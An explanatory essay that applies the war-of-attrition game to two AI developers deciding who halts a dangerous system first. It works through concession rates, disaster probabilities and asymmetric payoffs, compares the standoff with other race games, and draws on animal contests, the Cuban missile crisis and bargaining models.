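# The war of attrition over which rival halts a dangerous AI system first

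## When waiting for a rival to halt becomes a war of attrition

A war of attrition is a game in which every player loses something by waiting and the player who gives way last wins a prize. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the continuous-time version to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who used it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Economists later applied it to firms in declining industries, where each firm hopes its competitor will leave the market first. The same game can describe two AI developers.

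Suppose two developers each run an AI system that could cause a disaster, and a disaster from either system would ruin both. Both want the danger to end, but a developer that halts (stops running or advancing its system) gives up customers and its place in the race, so each would rather the other halted. The standoff is the period in which both keep going while each waits for the other to halt.

### The payoffs and the cost of waiting

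A standoff between two developers can end in four ways for each of them, and each outcome has a payoff, a number for how much the developer values it. If the rival halts first, the developer is left with the market and the lead, and its payoff is W. If both halt together, its payoff is J. If the developer halts first, it is safe but loses the lead, and its payoff is L. If disaster strikes while both are still waiting, its payoff is −D. The analysis depends mostly on two differences between these payoffs. The prize of outlasting, V = W − L, is how much better it is for a developer to see the rival halt first than to halt first itself. The disaster loss, X = L + D, is how much worse disaster is than halting first.

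The waiting becomes a war of attrition under three conditions:

- Each developer prefers the rival's halt to its own, so W is above L.
- Each prefers halting first to running on together until disaster strikes.
- Every month of delay costs both of them something.

In an AI standoff, the main harm from delay is added risk, usually measured by the hazard rate λ, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The total is a little under 12 percent because each month's risk matters only if no disaster happened in the earlier months. At a constant hazard rate, the probability of disaster by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which approaches 1 if nobody ever halts. The same 1 percent a month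 gives about 21 percent over two years and 45 percent over five.

How a halt changes the hazard rate depends on what the developer stops doing. Gan separates the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A developer that only stops training removes the second danger at once. The first continues, though in Gan's model it shrinks as safety researchers learn more. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise assume that systems that have advanced beyond safety research stay dangerous during a pause. They also assume that a paused firm can restart whenever it likes. In the simplest war of attrition, a halt is permanent and the halted developer's systems pose no further danger.

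### Equilibrium and random halting

Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather be together than apart. Once they are at the same shop, neither gains by going to the other shop alone, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. Identifying these equilibria does not determine which one the friends will reach.

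A war of attrition between two AI developers can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose one halt ends the danger. If developer A is sure that B will never halt, A's best choice is to halt immediately, since waiting would only add risk before A halts anyway. If B is sure that A will halt immediately, B's best choice is to keep running. These choices form an equilibrium, but so do the reverse choices, in which B halts and A keeps running. When the two developers are alike, nothing in the game indicates which of them should halt.

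The rivals cannot solve this by both planning to halt on a known date. If both plan to halt on 1 March, either one gains by holding out until 2 March and getting W instead of J. If A plans to halt in March and B in April, A will lose anyway and would do better to halt now.

Two identical rivals are left with a mixed equilibrium, in which each halts at a random time and neither can gain by changing its odds. The concession rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that a rival halts, given that it has not halted yet. It is defined like the hazard rate, but for a halt instead of a disaster. In equilibrium, each rival's concession rate is just high enough to make the other indifferent between halting now and waiting a moment longer, because the chance of winning V in that moment exactly offsets the chance of losing X.

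In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) model two parties that each have a private estimate of what prevailing would be worth to them. Each picks a definite point at which it will concede, and a party with more to gain picks a later point. Its opponent does not know that estimate, so the halting time looks random to the opponent even though neither party chooses at random.

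### What the game becomes when a condition fails

Most arguments about AI races concern games other than the war of attrition. A quick way to tell the games apart is to ask what a developer would do if it knew its rival would halt, and what it would do if it knew its rival would keep its system running.

| | If the rival runs on, halting is better | If the rival runs on, running is better |
|---|---|---|
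| **If the rival halts, running on is better (W above J)** | War of attrition | Endless running, as in a prisoner's dilemma |
| **If the rival halts, halting too is better (J above W)** | Both halt immediately | Coordination problem |

The one-shot version of the top-left game is Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI safety risks, models brinkmanship as Chicken, capability races as the prisoner's dilemma, and the adoption of safe practices as the Stag Hunt, a coordination game.

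In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by continuing to run its system, whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if both halted. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries are in this position. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c.

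A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is 10 and a coordination game when c is 30. Raising c further never produces a war of attrition, because both countries lose the full c once either accelerates, and the other then has no reason to hold back alone.

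In a coordination problem, each side is willing to halt if the other does, but both keep running because each doubts that the other will. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described their own position this way in January 2026, when both favoured a pause on condition that every competitor joined it. If that is their real ranking, each prefers a joint halt (J) to continuing after the other has halted (W). Neither then gains by outlasting the other, so credible assurance that both will halt matters more than the ability to hold out.

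Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find that in the bottom-left game, which they call Safe Harmony, both states pause of their own accord once they regard loss of control as bad enough. They also find a case in which the leading state prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race. One side gives way there too, but the states don't try to outlast each other, because everyone can work out in advance which side it will be.

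The remaining condition is that waiting must leave the players worse off. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which players earn income while they wait and so have a reason to delay until a penalty for being last outweighs the benefit of waiting. AI developers earn revenue from the systems they run, so a standoff between them is a war of attrition only if the expected loss from another month of shared danger exceeds what a developer earns in that month. A developer that thinks the danger is remote may feel no pressure to halt.

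### Three ways to share the danger

Whether halting first is worth anything depends on how much danger it removes.

In the simplest case, which Sorokin and Winter assume, one halt ends the danger completely. The party that concedes gets a safe payoff of 1, its opponent gets 1 plus the benefit of prevailing, and both get 0 if disaster comes before either concedes. Their leading example is an international crisis of the kind that the strategist Thomas Schelling analysed, in which neither government chooses disaster but each chooses how long to risk it. The basic war-of-attrition model has the same structure, as does the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's sacrifice protects everyone. This structure fits an AI standoff if the danger comes from the rivalry itself, for instance because both developers skip precautions while they race.

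The war of attrition model fits much less well when two systems could each escape control, because halting one leaves the danger from the other. In the main case in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), each developer adds an independent chance of disaster, so the probability of a safe outcome is the product of the developers' separate probabilities of safety. If each of two systems has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent, and halting one lowers it to 20 percent. If this residual risk is q, the developer that halted first expects (1 − q)L − qD instead of L. The winner's expected payoff falls in the same way, because it would suffer in the disaster too.

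Fudenberg and Koh conjecture in *Racing to Ruin* that if a second system near the frontier adds to the danger, the first firm to stop makes racing safer for its rival, which may then race for longer.

The least favourable case is when the danger lasts until the last system stops. In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, for example, the hazard depends only on the most advanced system and ends when nobody is advancing. The RAND model is similar because one accelerating country is enough to create the whole shared cost. Under these conditions, a developer that halts alone gives up its position and gains no safety unless the rival halts in response. So the second condition for a war of attrition, that halting first is better than both developers continuing, holds only if the rival will notice the halt and respond fairly soon.

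### When moving first wins

Theorists who study the timing of decisions usually contrast wars of attrition with preemption. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), a paper on investment by competing firms, states the standard distinction that wars of attrition arise when moving second is an advantage, and preemption arises when moving first is. In an AI race, the move in a war of attrition is to halt, which each side puts off, while the move in a preemption race is to deploy, which each side hurries to do first. The same two developers could be in either game, depending on what they believe about the prize and the danger.

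*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the race to AGI as a preemption game. The first player to deploy pays an investment cost and, if the system is safe, collects most or all of its value. If the system is unsafe, leader and follower suffer the same ruin. The expected ruin therefore cancels out when a player compares the payoffs from leading and following, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision.

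Suppose the investment costs 1, the follower gets nothing, and the system has an even chance of being safe. In Tan's formulas, leading beats following when the system is worth more than 2. But if ruin means a loss of 10, deployment breaks even in expectation only when the system is worth 12, and if ruin means a loss of 100, the break-even value rises to 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and the break-even value the "suicide region". In this region, players deploy at an expected loss because following would be worse, and a larger catastrophe makes the region wider.

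The cancellation depends on assuming that somebody will deploy anyway. Tan makes the same point with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive war does discourage a first strike. A war of attrition is similar because halting reduces the danger, so a worse disaster increases the expected harm from each month of waiting. The two models therefore differ mostly in whether one developer's restraint makes anyone safer.

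An August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, sorts AI races by the probability of doom, the chance that the winner loses control of its system. The essay assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, and that only the winner's system can cause the disaster. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom is low. Above a crossover point it becomes a Stag Hunt, in which a joint pause is stable once each side trusts the other. The crossover is at 50 percent if doom is exactly as bad as victory is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

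Under these assumptions, the race never becomes a war of attrition, however likely doom is, because a developer that halts alone loses the race without reducing the chance of doom. It can become one if each running system adds its own independent danger and the loser of a safe race ends up no worse off than if nobody had built anything. The table compares the expected payoffs when victory has a payoff of 1, doom has a payoff of −9, and each system has an 8 percent chance of causing doom.

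| Outcome for one developer | The essay's assumptions | Separate dangers, harmless second place |
|---|---|---|
| Runs while the rival halts | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| Halts while the rival runs | −1.64 | −0.72 |
| Both run | −0.72 | −0.96 |

In the middle column, a developer whose rival keeps running should run too, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In the right-hand column, it should halt, but it would still prefer to be the one left running, which makes the game a war of attrition. Making only one of the two changes leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Even with both, a war of attrition arises only when each system's chance of causing doom is between about 5.3 and 10 percent. Below that range both developers run, and above it both halt without waiting for each other.

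## The basic model and how much risk the waiting adds

### Maynard Smith's animal contests

Maynard Smith's *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) analysed displays, in which animals compete without physical contact and the one that carries on longer wins. The winner gains v, for example from a better territory. Both animals lose time and energy until one of them leaves, so each loses m in a contest of length m.

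He looked for a rule for when to leave that could last in a population because no animal following a different rule would do better. A fixed leaving time fails for the same reason as a known halting date: an animal that stays slightly longer always wins. If all the animals stay longer than v/2, one that leaves immediately also does better, because the others lose more by waiting than they gain on average.

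Under the stable rule, each animal leaves at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of v, so an animal that is still displaying is as likely to leave in the next minute as it was in the first. In the terms used for AI developers, the concession rate is constant at 1/v. A contest between two such animals lasts v/2 on average. Each animal loses an average of v/2 by waiting and wins v half the time, so on average it does no better than if it had left at once.

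An animal doesn't benefit from showing how long it plans to stay, either. If animals could bluff, they would all signal that they would never leave. If their signals had to be honest, an opponent could outstay any animal that signalled a short time. Maynard Smith cites observations of Siamese fighting fish that fit both predictions fairly well. The contests varied widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end.

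Rational players could avoid the waiting by tossing a coin and having the loser leave at once. Maynard Smith showed that a population can settle contests the same way using any difference that both contestants can see, even one that doesn't affect who would win a long contest. In an experiment he describes, the primatologist Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, it avoided a conflict. Kummer later swapped the males' roles and used a different female, and again the male that was there first kept her.

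### The equilibria of the two-player game

In 1978 Bishop and Cannings extended the game to more general payoffs, for identical players who follow the same strategy. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out every equilibrium of the two-player game, including those in which the players use different strategies. "Complete information" means each player knows the other's payoffs.

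In the equilibria where one developer halts at once and the other never does, the risk of disaster is zero if the first halt ends the danger. These equilibria don't depend on an empty threat. If the developer that was supposed to halt is still running a month later, it expects its rival to keep running, so halting remains its best choice.

The remaining equilibria in an open-ended standoff involve random halting. Hendricks and colleagues show that one player may halt at the start with some probability, but both can't, because each would prefer to wait an instant in case the other halted. After that first moment, both halt at random at rates that depend on the payoffs. The probability of a halt at the start can be anything from zero to just under one, so there are infinitely many of these equilibria.

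Mixed equilibria are most likely to exist when the game has no final date or when the players are alike. The basic AI standoff has both features, though adding a deadline can change the result.

### Deriving the chance of disaster

Suppose two identical developers face a hazard rate λ while both run their systems, and the first halt ends the danger. Waiting costs them nothing apart from the risk of disaster. Developer A is deciding whether to halt now or wait for a very short time, dt. There is a chance h dt that B halts in that time, which would make A better off by V, the prize of outlasting. There is a chance λ dt of disaster, which would make A worse off by X, the disaster loss. A is indifferent when these balance:

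hV = λX, so h = λX/V.

The same calculation gives B's concession rate. The payoff from halting together, J, doesn't appear because developers that halt at random moments almost never halt together.

The general equation in Hendricks and colleagues gives the same rate. It divides how fast the payoff from giving way falls by the current advantage of outlasting the rival. In the AI standoff, both quantities shrink in proportion to the chance that disaster has not yet happened, so their ratio stays constant.

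The standoff can end with a disaster, at rate λ, or with a halt by either developer, at rate h each. The chance that disaster comes first is its share of the total rate:

λ/(λ + 2h) = V/(V + 2X).

Suppose L = 0, W = 10, D = 100 and λ = 1 percent a month. Then V = 10 and X = 100, so each developer halts at a rate of 10 percent a month. Including the 1 percent rate of disaster, the standoff ends at a total rate of 21 percent a month, so it lasts 4.8 months on average. One standoff in 21 (4.8 percent) ends in disaster before either developer halts, and the rest are split evenly between A halting and B halting. Half of all standoffs end within 3.3 months, but about 8 percent last longer than a year.

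Of the 21 standoffs in this example, a developer gains 10 in each of ten standoffs and loses 100 in one, so its expected payoff is 0, the same as if it had halted on the first day. As in the animal contests, the expected losses from waiting cancel the expected gains.

The chance of disaster is 4.8 percent if neither developer halts at the very start. It falls to 2.4 percent if one of them halts then with probability one half, and to zero if one is certain to halt then. So 4.8 percent is the highest risk in any equilibrium of this example.

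The result depends on how large the prize is compared with the disaster loss, D. If the prize rises from 10 to 50, each developer halts at a rate of only 2 percent a month, and the chance of disaster rises to 20 percent. If D rises from 100 to 1,000 instead, the standoff lasts about two weeks on average and the chance of disaster falls to 0.5 percent. However, each developer's expected loss from disaster rises only from 4.8 to 5.0, because the lower probability offsets the greater damage.

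D includes only what the developer itself would lose. Even if a disaster would also do enormous harm to everyone else, developers who ignore that harm wait just as long, and the chance of disaster stays at 4.8 percent.

### Why the hazard rate drops out

The chance that the standoff ends in disaster, V/(V + 2X), doesn't depend on the hazard rate λ. If λ doubles to 2 percent a month, each developer's concession rate also doubles, to 20 percent a month. The average standoff then shortens from 4.8 months to 2.4, which offsets the higher monthly risk and keeps the chance of disaster at 4.8 percent.

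A rising hazard gives the same result. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month at first and 3 percent a month later. Each developer's concession rate is then 10 percent a month at first and 30 percent later, so at both times a disaster is one-tenth as likely as a halt by A and one-tenth as likely as a halt by B. The same result appears if we measure time by accumulated hazard instead of by the calendar. A faster rise in the hazard makes this clock run faster, but the developers make the same choices at each reading. The only condition is that the accumulated hazard keeps growing without limit, because the standoff might never end if the danger faded away.

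In this model, better safeguards that halve the monthly hazard without changing V or X leave the chance of disaster the same, because both developers wait twice as long. The safeguards reduce the total risk only if they also do something else, such as making the remaining system safer after the standoff ends.

Escalation that raises the hazard changes how long the standoff lasts but not how likely it is to end in disaster. The subtitle of Nalebuff's (1986) *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, "The Neutrality of Escalation", fits this result.

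The neutrality result limits a well-known bargaining tactic, the subject of the chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) explains that a government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because the war would destroy it too, but it can credibly take a smaller step that makes an accidental war more likely. Schelling compared the two sides to climbers near the edge of a cliff who would both fall if either slipped.

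In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, a developer gains nothing by raising the shared hazard. Doubling it makes both developers twice as quick to halt, so each still has a 47.6 percent chance of outlasting the other. Extra risk can help one developer only if it affects the two differently, for instance because one has more to lose.

Research on deterrence also finds that added risk can have opposite effects. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, published in 2025, models conventional wars that can turn nuclear by accident. This danger makes war worse for both sides, but it can either raise or lower the amount a state must spend on conventional forces to deter an attack.

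### When the neutrality fails

The hazard rate drops out because shared danger is the only cost of waiting. Other costs and benefits that build up month by month don't rise and fall with the hazard, so they upset the balance. If each developer earns r a month during the standoff and pays an extra cost c a month, the indifference condition becomes:

hV + r = λX + c.

Suppose each developer earns 0.5 a month from running its system and would lose that income by halting. In the running example, waiting a month adds 1 to expected disaster losses, and the income offsets half of that. The concession rate therefore falls from 10 to 5 percent a month, and the chance of disaster rises to 9.1 percent.

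If the income is 1 a month, it covers the whole expected loss and neither developer has a reason to halt. Both keep running until the hazard rises above 1 percent a month or, if it never does, until there is a disaster.

With income in the model, a lower hazard can make disaster more likely. The following figures keep the income at 0.5 a month and change only the hazard:

| Hazard per month | Each developer's concession rate per month | Average length of standoff | Chance of disaster |
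|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 3.1 months | 6.3% |
| 1% | 5% | 9.1 months | 9.1% |
| 0.6% | 1% | 38 months | 23.1% |
| 0.5% or less | 0% | Until disaster | 100% eventually |

Safety work that cut the hazard from 1 to 0.6 percent a month would therefore more than double the chance of disaster, because the developers would wait about four times as long. The developers would be no worse off on average, since the extra income would exactly offset their own extra risk, but people outside the two companies would bear the extra risk without that income.

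Developers concede sooner if waiting has an extra cost, such as spending on computing power that they need only while the race continues. An extra cost of 0.5 a month raises each developer's concession rate to 15 percent and lowers the chance of disaster to 3.2 percent. A government could create such a cost with a monthly charge on running dangerous systems. The charge would reduce the risk by shortening the standoff, even if it didn't make the systems safer.

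The danger that remains after the first halt affects the total risk without changing the concession rate. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the system still running causes a disaster later. The developer that halted first now expects −20 instead of 0, and the one still running expects −12 instead of 10. The prize for outlasting the rival falls from 10 to 8, and the disaster loss falls from 100 to 80. Both fall by a fifth, so their ratio is unchanged and the concession rate stays at 10 percent a month.

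The total risk is much higher, though, at 23.8 percent. Disaster strikes during the standoff in 4.8 percent of cases. In the other 95.2 percent somebody halts first, but 20 percent of those cases still end in disaster, which adds 19 percentage points. Most of the danger now comes after the standoff, so a settlement that only made one developer halt sooner would remove little of it.

The timing stays the same only if the residual risk doesn't depend on when the halt happens. If both developers are building more dangerous systems while they wait, a later halt leaves a greater residual risk. That gives each of them another reason to halt early.

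Residual risk also does more damage when the developers earn income from running their systems. With an income of 0.5 a month and a 20 percent residual risk, the concession rate falls to 3.75 percent a month, because the residual risk makes halting less useful while the income from waiting stays the same. The chance of disaster during the standoff is then 11.8 percent, and the total chance of disaster is 29.4 percent.

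### Would developers really halt at random?

Randomising is the least realistic part of the model. It is hard to imagine a board of directors deciding at random each month, with a 10 percent chance of halting. A developer that is indifferent between halting today and halting in March also has no reason of its own to choose the exact odds that keep its rival indifferent.

The usual defence is that each side has a definite plan that only looks random to its rival, as in Sorokin and Winter's model. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) discuss the same idea for animals, whose plans might depend on private information such as how hungry they are. The remaining prediction is that standoffs vary widely in length.

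But private information doesn't determine which equilibrium the rivals will reach. Nalebuff and Riley find a continuum of equilibria in which the two sides behave differently, even when the only visible difference between them has no effect on their payoffs. One side may be very persistent and the other quick to give up simply because both expect this.

Some economists think equilibria with an immediate halt deserve more attention. Hendricks and colleagues mention work by Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson that argues for selecting them. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, also question the usual focus on mixed equilibria. They study players whose payoffs fluctuate randomly during the contest and who differ in what they get from leaving. Both features are plausible for AI developers, whose revenue and prospects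 change from month to month.

If one developer halts immediately, the 4.8 percent figure overstates the risk. But the two must agree on which one will halt. If each expects the other to do it, both keep running their systems, and the risk builds up until at least one changes its mind.

### What happens when payoffs are private

Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island. In their model, each day brings a chance of accidental war, and neither government knows how much the other fears one.

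Their game has thirteen steps, one for each day of the crisis. A government that concedes alone loses 1, and its opponent gains 1. Each government's loss from disaster is a number between 0 and 10 that only it knows, with every value equally likely. There is a one in ten chance that a government would lose less from disaster than from conceding, in which case it would never concede. The daily risk of disaster starts at 1 percent and reaches 100 percent on the last day, when US invasion plans would have gone into effect. The risk for the middle of the crisis is based on President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war was 20 percent or more.

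In this model, the governments that most fear disaster concede first. Each day without a concession therefore makes it more likely that both sides are hard-liners, and the chance of a concession falls sharply in the last two days. The cumulative risk of disaster grows with each day without a settlement, reaching about 60 percent by the end. Dixit and colleagues stress that their inputs are guesses, so the figure is only a rough indication of the danger.

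When payoffs are known, rivals learn nothing new from how long a standoff has lasted. If neither developer in the running example has halted after two years, the chance that the standoff will end in disaster is still 4.8 percent. When payoffs are private, that chance can rise as the standoff continues. In a continuous-time version of the Cuban game with the same payoffs, the chance of disaster in the symmetric equilibrium is 17 percent at the start. If the standoff lasts until only governments with a disaster cost below 2 are still holding out, the chance that it will end in disaster rises to 61 percent.

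How fast the hazard rises still makes no difference in the continuous-time version, because each government's choice depends on how much risk has built up. The danger after a long wait does change, however. A long AI standoff would be a bad sign if the developers that most fear disaster tend to halt early.

### Mistakes about the danger, and payments for halting

Dixit and colleagues also suggest that the Cuban crisis lasted so long because both sides underestimated the risk of war. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the US working groups, recalled that he and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They did not know how far the leaders were losing control of events. A US spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, a local Soviet commander had another shot down over Cuba, and the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo.

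This kind of mistake can still raise the total risk despite the neutrality result, because developers respond to the hazard they believe in. Suppose the true hazard is 1 percent a month, as before, but both developers think it is 0.5 percent. Each then halts at a rate of 5 percent a month instead of 10, and the chance of disaster rises to 9.1 percent. If they think the hazard is 0.1 percent, each halts at a rate of 1 percent a month and the chance of disaster is 33 percent. Information that corrects the mistake can therefore greatly reduce the total risk, even if the systems stay just as dangerous.

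The crisis also shows that rivals can bargain as well as run or halt. By 25 October the Soviet leadership was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a US promise not to invade Cuba, but it decided to seek a better deal first. Two days later, Kennedy offered that promise and the removal of US missiles from Turkey, provided the Soviets kept the Turkish part secret. Khrushchev had apparently decided to back down before he received the offer.

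In the basic model, the developer that halts first gets nothing from its rival. A payment for halting would shrink the prize for outlasting the rival, because halting would be worth more and winning less. In the running example, a payment of 4 would leave the winner with 6 and the other developer with 4. The prize would fall from 10 to 2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 4.8 percent to about 1 percent. A payment of 5 would leave both equally well off and remove the reason to wait, as long as the developer that halts can trust its rival to pay.

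## Which side halts first when the rivals differ

Identical developers are equally likely to halt first. Real rivals differ in how much they would lose from a disaster and how much they would gain by staying in the race. In the mixed equilibrium, the side with more to fear usually halts last, though one might expect it to halt first.

### The asymmetry paradox

Suppose a cautious developer has a disaster loss X of 400 and a careless one has an X of 100. Both have a prize V of 10, the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, and the first halt ends the danger. The cautious developer loses 4 on average by waiting another month, so it will wait only if the careless developer's concession rate is 40 percent a month. The careless developer loses 1 on average, so it will wait even if the cautious developer's concession rate is only 10 percent a month. The careless developer therefore halts first in 80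 percent of the standoffs that end in a halt.

Each side's concession rate depends on the other side's payoffs, not its own. Suppose two developers both start with an X of 100, and then one learns that a disaster would harm it four times as much as it had thought. If its rival knows this, the first developer halts no faster than before, while the rival, whose own payoffs haven't changed, halts four times as fast. The chance of disaster falls from 4.8 to 2 percent only because the rival halts faster.

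In the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) considers two players who have the same waiting costs but value winning differently, one at 10 and the other at 5. The player with the smaller prize wins two-thirds of the time. Levin finds this strange and suggests that, more realistically, that player would drop out immediately.

Other theorists agree. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the mixed equilibrium "quirky", and Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls its prediction "implausible". The arithmetic is correct, but small doubts about the rival push the game towards an immediate halt by one side or the other. The cautious developer should halt immediately if it expects its rival to halt at a rate slightly below 40 percent a month, and the careless developer should do so if it expects a rate slightly below 10 percent.

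### Why the weaker side might halt at once

Both kinds of immediate halt are equilibria when the payoffs are known. Theorists choose between them by adding a small imperfection to the game and seeing which equilibrium remains.

A developer's strength, measured in time, is V/(λX), the number of months of danger after which its losses would equal the value of the prize. The careless developer has a strength of 10 months and the cautious one 2.5 months.

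For the careless developer to halt at once, it must believe that the cautious one would run forever. In the basic game this threat costs nothing, because the careless developer gives way before anyone tests it. Myatt makes such threats costly in three alternative ways:

- Each player has a small chance of being unable to stop, so a rival that plans to wait forever might really have to.
- The winner pays part of the cost of the time it had planned to wait, even if its rival leaves early.
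- A distant time limit ends the contest, and chance then decides who gets the prize.

Any one of these changes leaves a single equilibrium. As the change becomes very small, the weaker side's chance of giving way at the start approaches 100 percent, if the two sides' strengths differ in the way Myatt specifies.

Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, reach a similar result when both players' payoffs are known. They add a specific "irrational" strategy for each player. For some choices of these strategies, but not all, the only equilibrium left is one in which the weaker player concedes immediately. Other things being equal, the more impatient player counts as weaker.

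### When neither side knows how worried the other is

A developer may not know how much its rival fears a disaster. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models a similar uncertainty between two firms that each know their own costs but not their competitor's. The longer the competitor stays in the market, the more pessimistic a firm becomes, because a competitor with high costs would probably have left already.

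The same reasoning applies to two AI developers that each know only their own X. Suppose each believes the other's X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, with V and λ unchanged. If both follow the same strategy, the standoff develops as follows.

A developer with a larger X loses more from each month of waiting, so it plans to halt sooner. At any moment, developers with an X above some borderline value x have already halted, those below x are still waiting, and one exactly at x is indifferent. For that developer, hV = λx, so the concession rate h is x/1000 a month. This rate must also match the speed at which the borderline moves down through the remaining values. Together, the two conditions give x = 1000/(5 + t) after t months.

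| Months without a halt or disaster | Largest X still running | Each side's concession rate per month | Chance that the standoff lasts this long | Chance that it ends in disaster from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | 100% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 100 | 10% | 24% | 8.0% |
| 15 | 50 | 5% | 5.4% | 14% |
| 45 | 20 | 2% | 0.6% | 27% |

The paradox disappears in this equilibrium. The more worried developer always halts first, unless disaster comes before either halts. A developer with an X of 160 plans to halt after about five weeks, while one with an X of 40 plans to wait 20 months.

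The rivals who remain in a long standoff are therefore the least worried. Each developer acts on the loss it expects, so some of those who remain may have little to lose, while others may underestimate the damage.

Which developer halts first also matters if the other's system remains dangerous. Suppose the residual risk is 5 percent when the cautious developer is still running and 30 percent when the careless one is. If these risks don't affect when either developer halts, the average residual risk is 10 percent in the mixed equilibrium, where the careless developer halts first 80 percent of the time. It is 30 percent if the cautious developer always halts first, so this more believable outcome can also be more dangerous for everyone else.

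But Nalebuff and Riley found that private information doesn't remove the other equilibria. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that the standard game always has a continuum of equilibria (*Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, 2026).

One of their examples has the same mathematical form as the AI standoff in the table. In one of its equilibria, developer B halts at once if its X is above 100, while developer A never halts if its X is below 100. If A's X is 160 and B's is 110, B would halt at once and A would outlast it, although A has more to lose. A has this advantage only because both developers expect it to hold out longer, not because of anything about the developers themselves.

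### Being strong and looking strong

When the two sides look different from the start, Myatt's imperfections favour the side that looks stronger, so the other side tends to halt first. But the side that looks stronger may not be, since a developer that outsiders expect to be worried may privately be quite relaxed.

Myatt gives an example, restated here in months. One side's strength averages 10 months and the other's 6.7 months, and a time limit ends the contest after 100 months. A typical player on the apparently weaker side has a 37 percent chance of being the stronger of the two, but only a 15 percent chance of winning. With a longer time limit, its chance of winning would fall towards zero. Myatt concludes that the weaker side's exit is "rapid" rather than instant when the imperfection is small but real.

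This argument depends most on how likely each player is to be extremely strong, because only a very strong player can carry out a threat to wait for a very long time. A player with lower expected strength can therefore look stronger if its rival is less sure how strong it is. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, confirms that greater uncertainty about a player's strength tends to help that player.

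A secretive AI developer might seem almost indifferent to disaster, which gives its rival more reason to halt first. A developer that explains in detail which disasters it fears leaves its rival less uncertain and loses this advantage. If this reasoning is right, developers have a strategic incentive to conceal their fears, even when openness would help everyone estimate the hazard.

### Imitating a developer that will never halt

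Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study two people dividing a sum of money. Each has a small chance of being a committed type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A flexible bargainer can imitate a committed one by refusing to move, but reveals that they are flexible as soon as they offer a compromise. When both can make frequent offers, the bargaining becomes a war of attrition. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that laboratory subjects do imitate committed types.

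The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely it is to be committed. In equilibrium, both sides must become certain at the same moment that the other is committed. If all flexible A-types had conceded by month 10, a flexible B would have no reason to wait until month 20, because the remaining A would never concede. The side whose flexible types would otherwise take longer to concede therefore concedes at the very start with some probability, so that both sides reach certainty together. The basic game has many equilibria, but this requirement leaves only one for given initial demands.

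Levin's general formula can be applied to the cautious and careless developers. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being committed never to halt. If flexible careless developers halt at a rate of 40 percent a month, all of them would have halted after 11.5 months. At a rate of 10 percent a month, flexible cautious developers would need 46 months. The cautious developer therefore has to halt at once about 97 percent of the time.

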